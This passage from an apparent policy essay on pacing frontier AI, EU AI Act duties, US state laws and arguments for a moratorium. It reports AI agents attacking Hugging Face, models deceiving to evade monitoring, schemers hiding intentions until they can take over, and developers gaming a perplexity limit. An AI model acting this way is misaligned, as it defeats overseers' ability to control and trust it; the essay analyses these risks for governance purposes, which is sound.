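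These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will stop expensive work when it finds a fault. But both began after containment had failed, so they are more like correction than precaution. They also provide no evidence about faults that OpenAI missed or considered minor.

### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

Iterative deployment limits how far each model goes beyond the one before, but not how quickly one follows another. Ten small steps in a year leave society no more time to adapt than one large step. Several developers now also want what they call *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up.

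In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for gradual release in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues first that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it now does more of the work of building its successors. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds a better one without human guidance. His second reason is the attack by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

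When others first proposed slowing down in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in it because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not plan, deceive or hack well enough for anyone to study those dangers in them. Today's models can, so he thinks that even a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning applies to any delay, because waiting has option value only if somebody can learn something in the meantime. A developer that asks for more time should therefore be able to say how it will use it.

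Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work in a similar way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

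OpenAI has also brought in outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's rules for them cover conflicts of interest, disputes with the company and publication of the results. Embedded evaluators partly answer the objection that only the developer sees the evidence, but they do not by themselves change who makes the decision.

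At the end of November, Amodei proposed turning parts of the plan into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing itself. According to Parekh, the proposal would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally, and not only at release, where some state laws already apply. It would also let the government or licensed testers block both a release and internal training. Above certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

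The speed limit is the most novel part. The law Amodei proposes would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During those two weeks it won't use the new model for research on making future models more capable, but its safety and security teams may use it.

A rough calculation shows how much the length matters. Suppose each model helps to build its successor, and a new one would otherwise take 120 days.

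| Wait before the new model may help | Most generations possible in a year | Time added to a 120-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 | 12% |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | 6 | 50% |
| 90 days (upper end of the proposed law) | 4 | 75% |

A 14-day delay hardly slows anyone down while new models arrive every few months. It would begin to matter if AI sped up research so much that a new generation took only weeks. Even these figures overstate the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The more certain benefit is that safety teams get exclusive use of the best model for a while, and 60 days of that is much more useful than 14.

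Anthropic also delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve *alignment*, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. In that respect, the delay is more precautionary than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also shows some sign of using the time. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

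### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

On the same day, 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

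The limits would apply even to an AI system whose goals were exactly right. Altman and Brockman's reason is that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Most of the safeguards discussed so far are meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, but this proposal also addresses whether people could still overrule a system with good goals.

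The proposal is strongly precautionary in principle, since the developer bears the burden of proof at every threshold, but it lacks important details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for what happens if a company breaks the rules. Its only guidance on the first threshold is that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is harsh, but it will be hard to refute until someone specifies a numerical limit.

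OpenAI suggests that the number should measure *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's scores.

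Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, it captures little of an agent's ability to use tools and recover from its mistakes while repairing software for a day.

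Kaplan also thinks the score is easy to game. A developer approaching a limit would want its model to look worse on the test. It could make the model less confident in every prediction, which would raise the perplexity without changing which word the model ranks first.

His most serious objection is that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep improving its models while staying under the limit. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore shift progress towards a kind of training that OpenAI paused in August for safety reasons.

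A threshold could still be based on several measures, including tests of what models can do as agents. But developers would have to agree on the measures, and each would have some reason to prefer the tests on which its own models seemed furthest from the limit.

### Who decides, and what waiting costs

In every case so far, the developer chose the size of the step, the evidence and the rule for stopping. For example, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the company's training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has not said what would satisfy it, so outsiders will not be able to tell in January whether it kept to its standard or lowered it. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

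This problem remains even if developers have good intentions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position.

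Developers are more inclined to complain that caution makes them lose their lead. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for safety monitoring during development at 20%. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

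Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, and Parekh puts the rise in early trading at about 8%. One morning's share price is poor evidence about long-term competition, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. Still, caution does not always cost a company money immediately, and customers who worry about security may prefer a careful supplier.

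Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company, Anthropic, waits 14. The most likely explanation is that he believes the longer wait is right but Anthropic cannot wait that long unless its competitors do too. If so, competition has already led one of the most safety-minded developers to wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks every developer should.

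The developers reply that shared standards would remove the penalty. Suppose one company would finish a new generation of models on 1 March and its rival on 1 May. The first would fall behind if it alone had to wait 75 days, but if both had to wait, it would keep its two-month lead and each would do 75 more days of safety work. OpenAI makes the same argument for shared limits. Amodei also describes what he calls a *race to the top*, in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts better staff, so its rivals copy the practice. He says he has often seen this happen when candidates told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic.

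This reply is sound but limited. Companies most readily copy practices that cost little or attract recruits, and a long delay does neither. Delays require an agreement between companies, which is difficult for rivals to make because agreeing to hold back products raises concerns under competition law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support, which has been uneven. By Parekh's account, Washington called Amodei's September proposal a hoax, although Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

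An agreement among American companies also leaves out China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If a wait of 60 to 90 days fully delayed each of four successive generations of models, the total delay would be eight to twelve months, which could erase the lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because other research would continue during each wait. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on advanced chips while seeking an understanding with China. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

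Shared standards would also need an enforcer, or the company that cheated would gain most. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government and licensed testers would enforce the standards and could stop a release that the developer thought safe. Developers would still plan the steps, but they would have to convince the enforcers before taking them.

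## The case for legal proof of safety before deployment

Supporters of legal proof think that those who gain from a deployment should not be the only judges of its risks. They want the law to require the developer or deployer to show that a system is safe enough before anyone relies on it, and to demand more evidence where the possible harm is greater. A film recommender would need no proof, while a system that decides which patients an ambulance reaches first would need a lot.

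Even a careful company can profit from releasing a model that does more harm than good. Suppose a company worth $20 billion expects to earn $500 million from a release, and everyone agrees that the release has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless other people gain at least $1.5 billion from it. But the company cannot lose more than the $20 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it expects to come out $300 million ahead. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The gap is a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits to correct harm, because a court cannot collect money that a bankrupt company does not have. A check before release works whether or not the company could pay for the damage afterwards.

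Two groups that advise the European Commission, its chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, took a similar position on 16 November 2026. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. The two groups would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's news page called it unusual for the two groups to issue a joint statement.

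Difficulty of reversal is a useful test because it doesn't require an estimate of probability. For example, a publisher can't recall a model after releasing its weights, regardless of how likely criminals are to misuse it. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. Without that ability, the authorities could not check a company's proof of safety, and a legal duty to provide it would achieve little.

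### An ambulance system under the EU AI Act

The advisers want governments to enforce Europe's existing laws, above all the European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*). The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead.

Suppose a company has written software that ranks emergency calls by how ill the patients seem, and wants to sell it to a regional ambulance service. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and barely regulates most others. Between these are the *high-risk* uses, which Article 6 defines partly through a list in Annex III that includes ranking emergency calls. A company can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural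 task. The company makes this assessment itself, but must document it, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The ambulance software would have little chance of qualifying, because it affects how long patients wait.

The Act's high-risk list mostly reflects what is at stake, which people often know even when they cannot estimate probabilities. They can see that a failure of the ambulance software could kill someone without knowing how often it fails. For a system with one stated use, that is enough to decide that the company owes evidence. Sorting systems by risk can still seem to require knowledge that policymakers lack, since the Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote the present chapter on them only after ChatGPT had appeared.

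The objection is stronger for uses that nobody has thought to list. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. When judging that risk, the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can correct the outcome, much as its advisers now recommend. But the burden of proof, which falls on the company for a listed use, falls on the Commission for an unlisted one. An autonomous agent that manages a family's savings could therefore escape the high-risk rules, even if its mistakes are hard to undo.

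Before selling the ambulance software, the company must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 9, on risk management, requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a tired dispatcher accepting every ranking without thinking. The company must remove the risks it can through better design, add safeguards against the others, and test the software against limits it set beforehand, such as ranking no more than one cardiac arrest in a thousand as non-urgent. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no number, so the company is the first to judge what is acceptable.

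Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the software so that dispatchers can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it. The ambulance service must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. As a public body, it must also assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

The next step is the *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including this one, Article 43 lets the company do this check itself. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European rules. If the software also counts as a medical device, the company must follow the medical device procedure instead, which often involves a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

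No outsider has to find the company's evidence convincing before dispatchers start to rely on the rankings, which is a light check for a law that people often describe as requiring proof of safety. The company must still produce the evidence, and if it neglects its duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Outside inspection can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a European certificate while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company's quality system but announced its visits in advance. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits or examine the implants. Critics of prior approval fear that AI companies will similarly satisfy inspectors with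 good documentation for unsafe systems.

The Act partly addresses this problem. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system dangerous can order the company to fix or withdraw it even if the system complies with every rule, so a certificate does not prevent such an order. But the authority must first discover the danger. Recent amendments help by giving the EU's AI Office powers to inspect premises, copy records and demand access to a system, though these powers apply mainly where the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

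### After the sale

Once the ambulance service starts using the software, Article 72 requires the company to collect data on how the software performs, following a plan that it must include in the technical documentation. If a patient dies and the company suspects that a ranking caused the death, Article 73 requires it to report the death within ten days. For most other serious incidents, the limit is 15 days. Article 20 requires the company to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules. If the company fails to act, national authorities can restrict or withdraw the system under Article 79.

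The duty to report applies only after harm, although a report may protect the next patient. A dangerous ranking that a dispatcher happens to notice and overrule does not count as a serious incident, even though it provides the same information about the software as one that causes harm. The Commission's advisers want people to learn from near misses as well, which would make reporting more precautionary.

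None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

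The delay matters more because Article 111 exempts older systems. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its ambulance software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, and it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A company that sells CV-screening software to private employers could keep the exemption indefinitely if it makes no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to release before the deadline, and may discourage them from redesigning an old system to make it safer.

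The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they could foreseeably produce such material and their providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Lawmakers acted after "nudification" apps had already spread and harmed people, but a new provider now needs safeguards before it enters the market.

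### Testing with real people

Companies need evidence from real use to prove that a system is safe, so a law that banned all use before proof would make that proof impossible. The Act therefore allows supervised tests. In a *regulatory sandbox* (Article 57), a company and a regulator agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it is sold. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage it causes. Every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, and the AI Office may now set up another for the whole EU.

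A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. The amended rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, require it to submit a plan to the national authority and obtain approval. A test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it by another six. But if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved in countries whose law permits this. In those countries, an understaffed authority could approve a risky test by default.

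Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company must tell them how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Article 60 separately allows the test only if these outputs can be reversed or disregarded in practice.

These conditions suit some systems much better than others. Job applicants can agree to a trial of CV-screening software, and an employer can reconsider someone the software rejected. A man having a heart attack can't read a consent form, and the Act's exception to consent covers only law enforcement. The Act requires a system's outputs to be reversible, but the patient needs the consequences to be reversible. Although a dispatcher can disregard a bad ranking, if she follows it she can't recover the ten minutes the ambulance spent elsewhere.

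The ambulance company might therefore start with recorded calls, and then try *shadow deployment*, in which the software ranks live calls but dispatchers do not see the rankings. The company would still have to work out how it may lawfully use the callers' data. It would also learn nothing from shadow deployment about how dispatchers behave when they can see the rankings, which is one of the risks it must assess.

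### Frontier models and three American laws

The company with the cyber model falls under a different part of the AI Act, because its model has no single use. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then, under Article 55, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

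The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with specialised training could be better at hacking. But a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. This partly answers the objection that risk categories depend on knowledge nobody has yet, because the computing threshold is used only to determine who has to look for risks. Even if the cyber model is above the threshold, the company needs nobody's approval to release it. The Commission can order the company to restrict or recall the model later, but this would achieve little if the weights were already public.

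Three American states regulate the same kind of developer with lighter rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a use that outsiders can hardly see.

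New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds yearly independent audits, which no state had required before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Main duties before harm | Main duties after an incident | Applies from |
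|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Risk management, human oversight, conformity assessment, monitoring | Report within 15 days, or ten after a death; correct or withdraw the system | 2 December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework; report with each new model | Report within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework | Report within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
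| Illinois, SB 315 | Published framework; annual independent audit from 2028 | Report the incident | Start of 2027 |

The state laws are precautionary in their timing, since a developer must publish its framework before anything has gone wrong. But they let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but has much less power over one whose rules are weak. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban.

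California's duty to report incidents mostly applies after someone has been harmed. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade controls or monitoring, even if it has hurt nobody, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Commission's advisers want people to learn from near misses of this sort.

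California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

### A claimed duty under international law

Some legal scholars think governments are not free to regulate the worst risks lightly. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk that it will cause human extinction. They point out that many experts think this risk is more than trivial, and that human rights law requires states to protect life. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, means that states may not wait for scientific certainty before acting.

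The claim about the precautionary principle is the weakest part. In 1998, in a dispute over beef from cattle treated with hormones, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization called it "less than clear" that states had accepted precaution as a principle of general international law. International courts have since been more receptive to the principle, but mainly in environmental cases. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the Uruguay River, that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty, but it refused to reverse the burden of proof. In 2011, in a case about deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

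Human rights law offers a better way to extend the precautionary principle from environmental law to AI, because it protects people from threats of every kind. The United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that a state's duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle to find that Romania had failed to protect people living near a gold mine that used cyanide. But cyanide was already known to be poisonous, and it had already leaked from the mine. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a court would first have to decide whether that threat is reasonably foreseeable.

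Recent diplomacy gives the argument only modest support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. In November, signatories to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) described a "collective responsibility" to protect citizens, businesses and institutions. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Leaders who call for mandatory tests seem to want a new rule, and "responsibility" in a diplomatic statement need not mean a legal duty.

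Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty might not require much. The main human rights treaty that protects life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not bind China, which signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified the treaty but denies that it applies outside American territory. Where the treaty applies, a state must take reasonable care to protect life but has a wide choice of methods. A government could argue that a law like California's was enough.

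A national court could make the duty more specific, as the Dutch Supreme Court did for climate change in *Urgenda* (2019). The court ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, citing the rights to life and to private and family life. It could set a figure because climate scientists and governments had already agreed on the range of cuts that developed countries needed to make. No comparable agreement exists on how much risk from AI is acceptable, or on what evidence would show that a developer had stayed within that limit.

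## The case for stopping until safety is agreed

Supporters of a moratorium argue that nobody should build the most capable systems until there is agreement on how much risk is acceptable. They want to stop developers before training begins because they expect a sufficiently capable system to be dangerous as soon as it exists, even if its developer never releases it.

Their best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).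 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The latest available count on the statement's website is 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that 64% of people polled by the statement's organisers agreed with it, while 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners' polls deserve some suspicion, but the gap is wide. The statement does not oppose AI in general, and its preamble says AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

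### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) put one argument for stopping into mathematical form in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their main example was genetically modified crops, but the reasoning applies to anything that could cause *ruin*, a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler who has lost everything cannot place another bet, however good the odds. People who keep accepting a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

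Suppose each new generation of AI has a probability p of causing ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving n generations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 generations is about 37%. If people instead learn enough from each generation to reduce the risk of the next by a tenth, that chance rises to about 90%.

| Generations | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 1% | Chance of survival if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time |
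|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 90% |

Ruin is therefore nearly certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough and the risks from different generations are independent. If there is a 99% chance that no generation is dangerous and a 1% chance that the first one is fatal, anyone who survives the first generation will survive the rest.

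Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. A thousand steps that each carry a 0.1% risk of ruin leave about a 37% chance of survival, the same as a hundred steps that each carry a 1% risk. Small steps protect against ruin only if people learn something along the way that makes later steps safer or persuades them to stop in time.

Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This argument goes too far, because stopping AI also has some chance of ending in ruin, for example if a society without advanced AI failed to contain a pandemic that it could otherwise have survived. If both choices risk infinite harm, comparing their expected harms gives no reason to prefer either. Supporters of a moratorium don't need to claim that the harm is infinite, because a 1% chance of killing eight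 billion people is already an expected loss of 80 million lives.

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because an accident would stay local. This limit also answers the objection that precaution would stop people crossing the road, since one pedestrian's mistake does not kill everyone else. By the same test, the rule does not cover software that ranks emergency calls, but it might cover an AI system that could copy itself across the internet.

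### When to plan for the worst case

*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limited the rule, using conditions suggested by John Rawls. Planning for the worst case is reasonable when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

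AI clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put it at 20%, but these are personal judgements.

Extinction is unacceptable, but the case for caution also requires that the cautious option's worst outcome be tolerable. A moratorium would not meet that requirement if enforcing it could start a nuclear war.

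The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable life may care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal.

The most disputed question is whether the threat is realistic. According to a review in Lawfare, the danger of extinction depends on how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Gardiner's conditions show which of these questions matter but don't answer them. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and disputes that any single rule can capture precaution.

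Sunstein rejects strong precaution as a general rule, but in *Laws of Fear* he accepted a narrower principle against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He still wanted regulators to consider what the precautions would cost.

### The first failure that nobody survives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Developers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so they can't simply give a system the goals they want. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 10* describes the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

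Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before and After. Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". Engineers normally learn by watching things fail and repairing them, but they can do this only Before. The methods they develop Before have to work After, in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

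An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to making your co-worker Bob dictator of a country. You might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so he has a reason to behave whatever his intentions are. A weak AI system may likewise behave well either because it has good goals or because it can't yet take over. If so, even a hundred safe small steps are little evidence of how it will behave once it can.

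Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed without a full test. The designers of a space probe cannot repair it by hand after launch, but they understand the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of the systems they train.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways people could intervene after a system becomes superintelligent, such as refusing it access to weapons or shutting it down. It finds them unpromising because the system could hack its way to the weapons, or prepare measures that take effect if anyone tries to switch it off.

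Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the best reply in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025). He argues that AI improves continuously and that people and their defences improve with it. He compares AI systems to many Bobs, who would start as interns and then manage teams before one became mayor of a real town. Barak finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures long before one that could kill everyone. Developers might ignore these failures, but they would then have missed many chances to respond.

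Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters reply that gradual progress still ends in conditions that nobody has tested. One commenter on Barak's post imagines AI systems that learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then catch and study only schemers too weak to hide their intentions reliably, and these may differ from the ones able to take over. One of Barak's co-authors on scheming research adds that observed misbehaviour may fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which would look like progress.

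The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of visible, survivable failure that Barak expects. But Yudkowsky and Soares can also expect weak systems to behave badly in ways that people notice, so the attack doesn't show which side is right.

A better test would be to develop a safety method on weaker models, leave it unchanged, and predict how well it will work on much stronger ones. Repeated success would support Barak's view. Researchers could also train models to conceal a known goal and ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it. If the auditors found it less often as the models became more capable, evidence from weaker systems would be less reliable. *IABIED book review* suggests treating the difficulty of alignment as a range of possibilities that evidence can narrow. This seems right, but it means that even excellent results would reduce but not eliminate the chance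 of a fatal last step.

### Fourteen days in the fog

Someone who expects no useful warning will find a slower pace inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (December 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. He wants Amodei to stop rather than slow down, and had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After learning that the wait was only 14 days, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

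Häggström supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The total delay is then 84 days, less than three months. On the same assumptions, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add about 12 to 18 months, which is much better but still too short if alignment takes decades.

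Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

His criticism of the 14 days is convincing. The case for one company stopping alone is weaker, because less careful companies could take the lead. The company would need to persuade governments or competitors to stop too, which is presumably why supporters of stopping put raising awareness in the name.

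### Enforcement and competition

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a halt that would apply to all developers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and be monitored. The ban would begin at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount.

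Inspectors would look for specialised AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

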